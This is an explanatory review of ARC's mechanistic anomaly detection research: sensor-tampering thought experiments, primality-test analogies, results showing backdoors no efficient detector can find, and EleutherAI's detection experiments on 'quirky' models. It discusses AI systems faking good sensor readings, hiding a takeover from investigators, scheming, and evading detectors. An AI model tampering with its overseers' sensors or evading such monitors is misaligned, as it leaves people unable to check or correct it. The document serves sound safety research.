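If an AI starts with five cameras and someone adds a sixth, Xu expected the AI to ignore the new one when choosing actions, because what counts as a safe diamond depends only on the first five. To include the sixth, people would have to collect new trusted inputs, using the old cameras to check that all was well, and then redefine normality from those inputs. They would have something to check against as long as some sensors stayed unchanged at each step. Xu thought this approach should work but had not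 thought it through, and said the danger was upgrading all the cameras at once.

### Unfamiliar events with harmless causes

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that comparison with trusted examples can correctly separate new harmless actions from sensor tampering. ARC itself drew attention to this critique in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), for readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

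Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond. The AI has never encountered nanobots in the trusted data, but it builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would cover this battle, with its unfamiliar physics, and still exclude tampering with a camera.

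The two-sensor test is an attempt at such a definition, and its result depends on what the sensors have in common. If the common factor is "the diamond is in the vault at the end", the battle is just another reason for the diamond to be there, and the input passes. If the explanation relies on "the diamond has not moved", as the physical explanation of the unchanged image did, the input fails for the same reason it does when the guard knocks the diamond off its stand.

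Matolcsi also reports a disagreement within ARC about how often such cases would arise. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Colleagues expected them only for more outlandish events, as long as the AI was otherwise harmless. ARC had no working algorithm, or even a clear idea of one, so Matolcsi was not sure the disagreement meant anything. Everyone agreed that some harmless events would set off the detector and that ARC needed a way to distinguish them from tampering.

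### Deleting part of a plan

ARC's later proposal starts from the fact that half-finished tampering tends to make sensors disagree. Suppose an honest AI plans to lock the door and post a guard. If we remove locking the door from the plan, a robber may take the diamond, but the cameras will still agree because they will all show an empty stand. If a dishonest AI plans to tamper with two cameras and we remove one of those actions, one camera will show a diamond and the other will not.

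The test would therefore give the predictor different subsets of the AI's actions. If the forecasts for any subset are inconsistent, the plan involves tampering. Matolcsi sees the two-sensor test as a forerunner of this idea. The older test removes connections from an explanation, while the newer one, as Matolcsi usually heard it discussed, removes actions from a plan.

The two sometimes disagree, as in Xu's lever example. The next table adds the sixth lever, which plays a recording into both sensors, and assumes that the trusted data contains no robberies.

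| Levers moved | Is the diamond safe? | Christiano's basic test | Two-sensor test | Deleting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| 4 and 5 | No | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 6 | No | Flag | Flag | Pass |

Deleting actions flags any plan that includes lever 4, because that lever by itself turns on only one of the two sensors. This may be an advantage if the owner wants no tampering of any kind. The failure on lever 6 is more serious. That plan has only one action, and deleting it leaves both sensors off, which is consistent, so the method does not flag the plan.

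Matolcsi raises a similar objection. An AI might build another AI or hire people to do the tampering. If we delete some of the steps by which it hires people, they will probably either do the whole job or not turn up, and the cameras agree in both cases. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera". That approach is closer to the two-sensor test and would also deal with lever 6.

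But Matolcsi never understood how deleting parts of an explanation would work. An honest defence of the diamond also relies on many facts, such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea whether the cameras would show a consistent picture if we deleted gravity from the explanation but kept the rest. The two-sensor test somewhat limits what can be deleted, because a sub-explanation must still account for nearly all the trusted behaviour and for each reading on the new input. However, the test still needs a list of what a sub-explanation may drop.

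It is also unclear why heuristic arguments are the right tool. If the AI wrote its plan in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. This is harder when people can't read the plan, but one could still delete or alter pieces at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, and watch for inconsistent forecasts. Matolcsi considers such experiments very promising but does not see how they depend on the rest of ARC's programme. He thinks the idea was a clever addition that ARC made after realising its original proposal failed on unfamiliar events.

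The number of subsets is another obstacle, though Matolcsi worries less about it. Five levers have only 32 subsets, but a plan with 100 separate actions has about 10³⁰. An efficient search might find an inconsistent subset without trying them all, just as comparing shares made it unnecessary to try every subset of disjoint mechanisms.

The remaining objection concerns a robber who also tampers. Suppose the robber wants to take the diamond and make both sensors show that it is still there. The AI responds with three actions: it builds a wall, protects the camera and protects the pressure plate. The complete plan is entirely honest. But if we delete the wall and the protection of the camera, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture, while the plate correctly registers that nothing is on it. The sensors disagree, and the test flags the AI for the robber's tampering. Two of the eight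 subsets of this plan lead to a disagreement. (If we delete all three actions, the robber fakes both readings and the sensors agree again.)

According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The two-sensor test might avoid it, because in the actual forecast the robber's tampering fails and the diamond is the only cause of either reading. Whether it does depends on what counts as a mechanism. If a sub-explanation may drop "the AI's protection stops the tampering", the robber's efforts can account for each reading separately, and the honest plan fails this test too. To prevent this, ARC would need a rule against dropping mechanisms that stop something from happening.

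### ARC's position on anomaly detection

Xu told Filan in 2023 that most likely none of this would work. But if ARC succeeded with inputs like those in training, Xu expected it to succeed with unfamiliar ones too.

Jacob Hilton of ARC agreed with much of Matolcsi's critique in a reply in the comments. The objections Hilton took most seriously concerned false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection, estimates of very small probabilities, and facts that a model has simply learned from its data, for which its weights contain no deeper explanation. Hilton reported that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all of these. But Hilton's own case for the research rested on a nearer goal than anomaly detection, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Hilton expected such a theory to be useful for something even if the present plans for using it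 changed.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View* fits this change of emphasis. It lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI and marks only anomaly detection as optional. The others are estimators that work from a model's structure, tools for finding that structure while training creates it, a way to deal with real-world data, and a definition of what the model should aim for. ARC would use these to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

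The last of those ingredients, a good aim, raises the vault problem again because it has to reward making the world good, not merely making the user think it is. According to a note in the text, anomaly detection would be valuable here because it could distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras. The author could not begin to say how such a detector would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many colleagues remained optimistic that one is possible.

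Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *Returning to ARC* defines those goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically, making this work with real-world data, and deriving accurate estimates of the models' behaviour. These goals do not include a test of whether a single output arose for the normal reason.

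In the comments on that text, Christiano explained how much estimates alone might achieve. People could use the estimator to find the chance that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and this chance should rise sharply when a model begins an attempt to take over. It would not rise if the model could arrange for the investigation to find nothing. In that case, people could estimate what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thought reliable answers to questions like this would provide most of what ARC wants but would still be far from bulletproof. He thought someone would eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

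## Mathematical examples: can two mechanisms always be told apart?

To refer to the causes of an observation, a detector has to be able to distinguish one cause from another. Christiano turned this requirement into a mathematical question. Suppose a program often outputs 1 on random inputs, and a heuristic argument explains why by treating two cases, A and B, separately. Is there always an efficient algorithm that determines which case an input falls under? If not, is there always a better argument that covers both cases at once, and so shows that they were never separate mechanisms? (An algorithm is efficient, in this sense, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.)

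Either result would make an explanation by cases easier to use. If an algorithm can separate the cases, the vault's owner can find which case produced a new forecast and compare that case's share with the tolerance. If a better argument merges the cases, the small share of a single case no longer matters, as happened when the two sign patterns of *a* and *b* turned out to be one correlation.

The difficulty arises if neither is possible. We might then know from an explanation that tampering produces 0.01% of the forecasts of a safe diamond, but nobody could tell whether it produced a particular forecast.

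Christiano described a possible counterexample, a program that outputs 1 on more than a tenth of random inputs. The argument for this shows first that some condition φ holds on a tenth of inputs, and then that the program outputs 1 whenever φ holds. No similarly simple argument avoids φ, and no efficient algorithm can check whether φ holds on a given input. Christiano did not know of any such program but was looking for one.

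### Programs whose cases are easy to separate

The simplest program with two mechanisms computes "A(x) or B(x)". To find out why it output 1, we can run A and B separately and see which is true.

A less obvious example is the determinant of a square table of numbers. It is a sum of products, some with a minus sign, and each product takes one entry from every row and column. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. It can be zero because every product contains a zero, as with the rows (2, 0) and (5, 0), or because the products cancel, as with (2, 3) and (4, 6), where 12 − 12 = 0.

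A program that outputs 1 when the determinant is zero does not record whether every product contained a zero or the non-zero products cancelled. We can tell these cases apart by running a slightly altered version of the program that first replaces every non-zero entry with a new random number. The determinant will still be zero in the first case, but almost certainly not in the second.

### The Fermat primality test

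Christiano's hardest example is the Fermat test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random *a* below *n*, divides *a*ⁿ by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Repeated squaring makes this fast, since a thousand-digit number takes only about 3,300 squarings and at most as many other multiplications.

Every prime passes. For *n* = 7 and *a* = 2, for example, 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Most composite numbers fail. For *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15. Some composites pass for some values of *a*. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes for *a* = 2 but fails for *a* = 3. Repeating the test with a different *a* removes most false passes.

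It does not remove the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every *a*. The cp-algorithms tutorial *Primality tests* gives the example 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

To see why 561 passes, take any prime *p* that divides *n*. If *p* does not divide *a*, then *a*^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. If *p* − 1 also divides *n* − 1, then *a*^(*n*−1) is a power of *a*^(*p*−1), so it leaves a remainder of 1 as well. Multiplying by *a* once more shows that *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder. (If *p* does divide *a*, both remainders are zero.)

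When *n* is prime, the only prime *p* dividing *n* is *n* itself, so *p* − 1 equals *n* − 1 and therefore divides it. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, the values of *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561. In general, *n* passes for every *a* exactly when *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each prime *p* dividing *n*, and no prime divides *n* twice. Primes meet this condition because they have only one prime factor, whereas Carmichael numbers meet it because *p* − 1 happens to divide *n* − 1 for each of several prime factors.

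There are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, so Carmichael numbers make up about 0.055% of the numbers that pass the Fermat test for every *a*. At a tolerance of 0.1%, Christiano's test could leave them out of the explanation. But applying Christiano's test to a particular number means determining whether that number is prime, and the Fermat test alone can't do that.

In Christiano's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a good picture on camera. Primes correspond to plans that protect the diamond, and Carmichael numbers to plans that tamper with the camera. Tampering may be very rare among random plans, but if an AI searches for plans with some extra property, nearly all the plans it finds may involve tampering.

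For example, suppose someone uses the Fermat test to look for a prime of the form 1296*k*³ + 396*k*² + 36*k* + 1, where *k* is a positive whole number. The first values of *k* that pass for every *a* are 1, 5 and 6, which give the Carmichael numbers 1,729, 172,081 and 294,409. The formula equals (6*k* + 1)(12*k* + 1)(18*k* + 1), so it never produces a prime, and every number the search finds is a false pass.

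ARC expects something similar, though less absolute, when people ask an AI to keep them safe. As the task gets harder, for instance because hostile AIs become more sophisticated, actions that protect people become rarer and may eventually be less common than actions that only make people look safe.

### Better primality tests

Other efficient tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so the Fermat test is not a full counterexample. The Miller–Rabin test also examines how *a*^(*n*−1) comes to have a remainder of 1, by repeatedly halving the exponent and checking the remainders, each of which is a square root of the one before. If *n* is an odd prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1 (that is, *n* − 1).

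For *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the exponents 560, 280 and 140 give remainders of 1, 1 and 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1, so 561 can't be prime. This also gives its factors, because 67 − 1 = 66 shares the factor 33 with 561, and 67 + 1 = 68 shares the factor 17.

According to *Primality Tests*, a page on Stanford's cryptography site, any composite number passes one run of Miller–Rabin with probability at most 1/4. Its chance of passing twenty independent runs is therefore below one in a trillion.

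Another test replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unknown. If *n* is prime, it divides the coefficients of all the terms between *a*ⁿ and *X*ⁿ in the expansion of (*a* + *X*)ⁿ, so only *a*ⁿ + *X*ⁿ remains when multiples of *n* are ignored. For 561, the *X*³ term also remains, because 561 does not divide its coefficient. The full expansion has *n* + 1 terms, so the test shortens it by treating *X*ʳ as 1 for some small *r*.

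These tests still leave a problem for ARC's programme. They resemble the Fermat test, but no general method derives them from the explanation of why numbers pass it. Both are also more complicated, so training could find the Fermat test without ever finding either of them. Mathematicians themselves knew the Fermat test but neither of these tests until the 1970s.

Christiano wanted a general procedure that takes a model, an explanation of its behaviour and some short advice, and returns an algorithm that separates the mechanisms. The advice might identify parts of the calculation to randomise, which is enough for the determinant. Christiano thought something similar might work for the test with *a* + *X*, but had not found it. Such a procedure would have to rediscover an important fact about primes without being given any facts about numbers, which Christiano called "a tall order".

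At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Whether primes and Carmichael numbers are one mechanism

Another way to resolve the problem would be to show that primes and Carmichael numbers pass by the same mechanism. The condition that *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 covers both, so it seems to be the merged explanation that Christiano's question allows.

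But it only explains why a given number passes. A heuristic argument also has to explain why about one in every ln *n* numbers near *n* passes. Christiano knew of no way to show this without first showing that primes are about that common, so primality remains a separate step in the argument.

A standard example from cryptography shows what a successful merger would look like. Let *N* be the product of two different large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and let *x* be a number that shares no prime factor with *N*. For each of the two primes, *x* has a sign, which is +1 if some square number leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by that prime, and −1 otherwise. The product of the two signs is the Jacobi symbol of *x*.

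The symbol is +1 when the two signs are the same. With *N* = 15, for example, it is +1 for 1 and 4, where both signs are positive, and for 2 and 8, where both are negative. A fast algorithm can calculate the symbol without using *p* and *q*, but cryptographers assume that when the symbol is +1, nobody can efficiently determine whether both signs are positive or both are negative without knowing *p* and *q*.

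Although these cases are hard to separate, we can explain how common the output is without separating them. Multiplying *x* by a fixed number whose symbol is −1 always reverses the symbol of *x*, so exactly half of all possible values of *x* have symbol +1. Neither this argument nor the fast algorithm uses the separate signs. The Fermat test is more troubling because Christiano knew of no comparable argument for it.

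Merging can still let a harmful case through, as it would here if two negative signs meant someone had tampered with the cameras. A positive answer to Christiano's question would therefore help only if sensor tampering were also a distinct mechanism.

### Finding an algorithm that separates the mechanisms

A reader of Christiano's text, Benton, pointed out that "being able to distinguish mechanisms" can mean two things:

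- For a given model, there is an efficient algorithm that determines which mechanism the model uses on any input.
- There is an efficient general algorithm that takes a model and produces such a separating algorithm for it.

The Fermat test satisfies the weaker requirement, because Miller–Rabin separates primes from Carmichael numbers. But this example doesn't show how to satisfy the stronger requirement. A detector would need to satisfy that one in practice, because its designers can't wait for mathematicians to study each new model. Benton doubted that even the weaker requirement holds for every program, but argued that it must hold for sensor tampering for anyone to align an AI capable of it. Otherwise, no efficient algorithm could distinguish good outcomes from faked ones.

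Christiano largely agreed but thought the stronger requirement was too strong as stated. Someone could obfuscate the program "A(x) or B(x)", rewriting its code so that it behaves the same but nobody can follow how it works. A separating algorithm would still exist, since one could undo the obfuscation and run A and B. But a general algorithm that receives only the obfuscated code has no efficient way to find that separating algorithm.

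Christiano compromises by giving the general algorithm some advice, as long as the advice is no harder to learn than the model. Scrambling the program required a secret key, and that key would be enough to unscramble it. If a training process could find the scrambled program, it should also be able to find the key. This version is harder to refute, but the detector then depends on learning the advice during training.

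### Whether the problem is one of capability

Another reader objected that a model lacks a capability if it confuses primes with Carmichael numbers. The reader compared it to a model whose cameras suffer from an unknown "etheric interference" that never affects the training data. The model can't learn about the interference, so it can't report it, and the remedy is better data. An AI also couldn't deliberately use a tampering method it doesn't know about.

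Christiano replied that an AI doesn't need to understand a Carmichael number to produce one. It can generate random numbers, run the Fermat test on each, and output the first one that passes. In the same way, an AI can consider many actions until it predicts that one will look good, and then carry it out. The concern is tampering that the model correctly predicts will produce a good picture. The model would make this prediction with the same rules it uses for ordinary pictures, and nothing in its calculations would mark the result as tampering. Interference that the model can't predict is not a concern here, because the search selects actions by their predicted results.

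The reader accepted this but doubted that such a model could exist. A simulation of physics represents intermediate events, so an open door or a covered lens should appear somewhere in it. The predictor would be like the Fermat test only if it got the final picture right through many shortcuts that never represent the difference. Christiano agreed that this would be a bizarre model and hoped to rule it out. So if the predictor represents the photograph, the thief with a photograph is a much easier case than a Carmichael number.

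### What to do if separation fails

If no efficient algorithm can recognise tampering, the problem also affects methods other than anomaly detection. ARC points out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not help, because no model could learn to predict them. Rewarding honest answers and studying the model's internal computation would fail for the same reason.

Christiano suggested three other approaches. The most direct is to make tampering harder than the real task, by using many different sensors and having AIs look for ways to defeat them. People would need to judge whether a given set of records could result from tampering, and could reject anything doubtful, so they would not need a sensor that reliably detects a takeover. One reader proposed putting a tag inside the diamond that continually proves its identity to the camera with a cryptographic secret.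 A thief would then have to extract the secret or reroute the tag's signal between two frames.

Christiano had two worries about this. If a "sensor reading" is whatever finally reaches a dataset in a data centre, a successful robot rebellion could rewrite it, however good the cameras were. It would also be dangerous to live in a world where the most capable AIs would tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power stopped them.

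A less demanding approach is to make the sensors so hard to fool that random actions almost never succeed. Tampering would then require a part of the AI that proposes actions aimed at fooling them, and perhaps that part could distinguish tampering from honest work even if the predictor could not. Christiano considered this assumption the main gap in the plan, because a proposer might also find successful actions without representing why they succeed. But the primality example does not easily carry over to proposers, so they may be a different problem.

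The last approach is to define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, design a detector that works for AIs that meet the definition, and check that a given AI does. Whether a number is prime is close to a bare fact, whereas a human face in front of a camera has parts and causes that a capable model would probably represent. People could test for this understanding, for example by monitoring how hard it is for the AI to honestly answer questions about a situation. Christiano called this approach more of a vague catch-all than the other two.

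### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

The 2024 work on backdoors by Christiano and colleagues gives formal results for the version of the problem with obfuscated programs. These results use the same game as their result on decision trees, in which a defender has to recognise the attacker's trigger.

An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. The defender uses the suspect function to label some random inputs and trains a new function on them. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input whose output the attacker changed, so the new function should give the original output on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority output, and rejects the input if that output differs from the suspect function's.

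This defence doesn't involve looking for a mechanism, and it may not help against a scheming model. Christiano and colleagues noted that learning produced the scheming model, so a method that relies on a similar learning process is unsatisfying. They saw more promise in defences based on examining how a function computes its output, but had few examples of them.

They prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of reasonable size, given two standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, then makes a version of the key that gives the same outputs everywhere except on the trigger and reveals nothing about the original output there. The altered program uses this key for ordinary inputs and returns a stored wrong answer on the trigger. The attacker obfuscates the whole program, and no efficient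 defender can then do noticeably better than guessing.

This altered program has two clearly distinct mechanisms, the keyed function and the stored answer. A trivial algorithm can separate them by comparing each input with the trigger, but no efficient algorithm can find that algorithm from the program alone. The theorem therefore rules out the stronger of Benton's two requirements, under the same cryptographic assumptions, but leaves the weaker one open.

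It also supports Christiano's compromise. A defender with the original key could calculate what the output on the trigger should have been, and the key is only as long as a single input. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction but could plausibly produce a network obfuscated in a looser sense. People who train a model can watch the whole training process, which may give them information like the missing key.

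Obfuscation is one reason ARC plans to look for structure as it forms during training. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC describes this monitoring as necessary for detectors to withstand a deliberately deceptive model. A lab that receives only the finished weights could not use this approach.

### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

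The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3*n* bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of their outputs would have about a one in a thousand chance of also ending in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has none because it turns the final zeros into ones.

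According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program that receives a circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice. For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice makes the checker accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The checker may make some mistakes. For example, if a circuit leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and shuffles the rest, the property holds with a probability of about 37%. The checker has to accept that structure as a good enough reason, even for circuits that lack the property.

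If the conjecture did not permit these mistakes, and required the checker to reject every circuit without the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, study when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that a surprising pattern in its outputs would call for an explanation. The answer depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input. In very wide networks, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if this function is nonlinear and averages zero when its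 input follows a standard normal distribution.

The output of ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not average zero. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, if a neuron's total inputs are uncorrelated for two different network inputs, the corresponding values in the next layer have a correlation of about 0.32, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes its average zero, and small correlations then shrink by about a quarter per layer. Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a new setting for the conjecture. The surprising property in this setting is that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative. They do not prove the conjecture for these networks, and their result covers random networks, not trained ones.

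If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in very surprising ways for no reason that anyone could efficiently check. A detector would then have no list of cases to work with. The Alignment Research Center has said it might change its research direction in that case. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not answer Christiano's question, because the checker receives a circuit and some advice, not a particular input. The checker could accept an explanation with cases A and B without being able to tell which one applies to *x*\*.

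The principle also doesn't imply that every rare event has a reason. Hilton gives the example of possibilities that take ten bits to describe. There are about a thousand of these, so if each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen by chance, and only a clear excess over that would need a reason. Similarly, some rare cases behind a model's good behaviour could be coincidences rather than mechanisms that a better explanation would unify.

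In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist. The hope is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it, so if gradient descent can find a complicated model, it can also find the explanation. Christiano takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, where people working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. The Fermat test fits that history, but the better tests came from new mathematics rather than an automatic search.

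ARC's best guess in 2026 is that the advice should be a compressed description of the model, perhaps a series of programs that could have produced it. For the board-game AI AlphaZero, the shortest program might contain only the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, while longer programs would run faster. But ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and the text says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

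## Experiments on trained networks

Nobody has a working method for finding heuristic arguments about large networks, so experimenters have tested mechanistic anomaly detection with simpler substitutes. Most fit a statistical model to a network's activations on trusted data. A more recent method changes the network's weights slightly and checks which inputs are affected in the same way. In nearly all the experiments, researchers trained the anomalous behaviour into the network, so they know which inputs the detector should flag.

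These experiments show whether a detector can notice a second mechanism. They reveal much less about false alarms on rare mechanisms, because none of them includes a rare harmless mechanism in the trusted data and then measures how often the detector flags it.

### Truthful Alice and unreliable Bob

The research group EleutherAI ran the first experiments of this kind. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to use a fixed faulty method when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob raises the first digit of the correct sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. To decide whether one statement contradicts another, he only checks for words such as "not" and "never",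 so he is sometimes right.

The trusted data were Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter, without having seen any of Bob's answers or any hard questions. This setup imitates situations where people can check only the easy answers.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, at each layer of the model to predict whether Alice would call the statement true. They collected the probes' outputs for each input into a list and fitted a single Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the lists from the trusted data. An input's anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the centre of the Gaussian.

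The usual measure is the AUROC, which is the chance that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary logistic-regression probes, the average AUROC over eleven question sets was 0.94, and seven sets were above 0.99. The lowest were 0.85 for capital cities, 0.83 for science questions and 0.78 for book authors. On these three sets, the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob. By design, each model's trusted data contained only one way of answering, which was to tell the truth.

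### What a single Gaussian treats as normal

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted data vary little. For a point *x*, it is √((*x* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ)), where μ is the mean of the trusted data and Σ is their covariance matrix.

Suppose a model has only two layers. Each probe gives about +2 if the model represents a statement as true there and about −2 if it represents it as false. Half the trusted statements are true, and each probe's output also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two outputs are *a* and *b*, the squared distance is

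(*a* + *b*)²/16.5 + (*a* − *b*)²/0.5.

A typical true statement, at (2, 2), has a distance of about 1. If the earlier layer represents a statement as true and the later layer represents it as false, the point is (2, −2) and its distance is about 5.7. Bob's wrong answers could well cause such conflicts, because Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth even for Bob, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's answer.

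But the point (0, 0) has a distance of zero, so it counts as perfectly normal even though it lies between the two groups of trusted inputs and far from both.

A single Gaussian also makes rare groups of trusted inputs look anomalous. Suppose some measurement is 0 on 99.9% of trusted inputs and 10 on the remaining 0.1%, where the guard puts the diamond back. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.316, so the inputs where the guard acts are 31.6 standard deviations from the mean. A new input at 5, which belongs to neither group, is closer to the mean, at 15.8 standard deviations.

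The guard's distance would be the same if the measurement were 20 or 1,000 instead of 10. When each group is a single point, the squared distance of a group with share *s* is 1/*s* − 1, which is 999 for the guard. This holds for any number of groups if there are enough dimensions to place them all independently. A cutoff of 1/ε − 1 then flags every group with a share of at most ε, exactly as Christiano's test does. With ε = 0.0005, the cutoff is 1,999. This passes the guard and flags a thief with a share of 0.0001, whose squared distance is 9,999.

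Real activations spread around the centre of each group, which makes the distances smaller. Christiano's test always flags a completely new mechanism, whereas a single Gaussian can miss one whose activations fall between familiar groups.

One could instead fit a separate Gaussian to each group and measure the distance to the closest one. This mixture would pass the guard and flag the point between the groups. But if the trusted data contained a group of tampered inputs, it would pass those too, so it acts like an any-case test. The distance to the nearest trusted input has the same weakness, since one tampered example is enough to let similar inputs through. Using the tenth-nearest trusted input would require about ten tampered examples, which is a tolerance of 0.25% with 4,000 trusted inputs.

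### Results by task

In the original experiment, a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name was Alice. EleutherAI made the task harder by using many names, some for truthful characters and others for unreliable ones. The trusted data contained four of the truthful names, and the test used names that were not in it. The truthful characters' test questions were also harder than the trusted ones, so a good detector had to avoid flagging harmless changes in both name and difficulty.

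On the language model Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted data was the Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves, with an average AUROC of 0.87 over ten tasks. The quantum entropy detector, which also uses the unlabelled test inputs, reached 0.94. It looks for directions in which those inputs vary more than the trusted data. EleutherAI pointed out that such directions may be easier to find when there are few kinds of anomaly. Bob has only one method, so all his answers can reveal the same direction. If every anomaly had a different mechanism, there might be no common direction to find.

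EleutherAI also used attribution patching to try to get closer to the reasons for an output. Attribution patching estimates how the output would change if part of the network's activations were replaced, and a detector can then compare these estimated effects instead of the activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently did better than methods that use only activations.

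*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) has the fullest results and covers Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted data again came from truthful characters answering easy questions, and the anomalies were unreliable characters answering hard ones. The next table gives the AUROC for detectors that used only trusted data. Its averages include some weak detectors, so the best result is often much higher.

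| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
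| Implication or contradiction | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Detection worked well for arithmetic in both models. On the other tasks, its performance varied for Mistral and it mostly failed for Llama. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

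Detectors had little to find in Llama on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, because it did not learn to answer differently for the two kinds of character. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was still poor. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

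On Mistral, quantum entropy detected Bob even on questions where he and Alice would give the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 where their answers would differ. Detecting Bob when he happens to be right is close to what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do. Still, the detector may have responded to the kind of character in the prompt rather than to the faulty method itself.

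### Whether varied trusted data explains the failures

The results may be poor because a single Gaussian describes normal behaviour with several mechanisms badly. Johnston and colleagues' results give some evidence against this, because they also tried the local outlier factor. This score compares the density of trusted data around a new input with the density around its nearest neighbours, so it can accept several separate groups, including a small one with enough members.

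If separate groups were the main problem, the local outlier factor should have done much better than the Mahalanobis distance. But across tasks and layers, the results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. On Llama, the local outlier factor stayed below 0.6 on all five non-arithmetic tasks. (Johnston and colleagues also tested a "Gaussian mixture", but it had one Gaussian for the trusted data and one for the test data, so it did not model several normal groups.)

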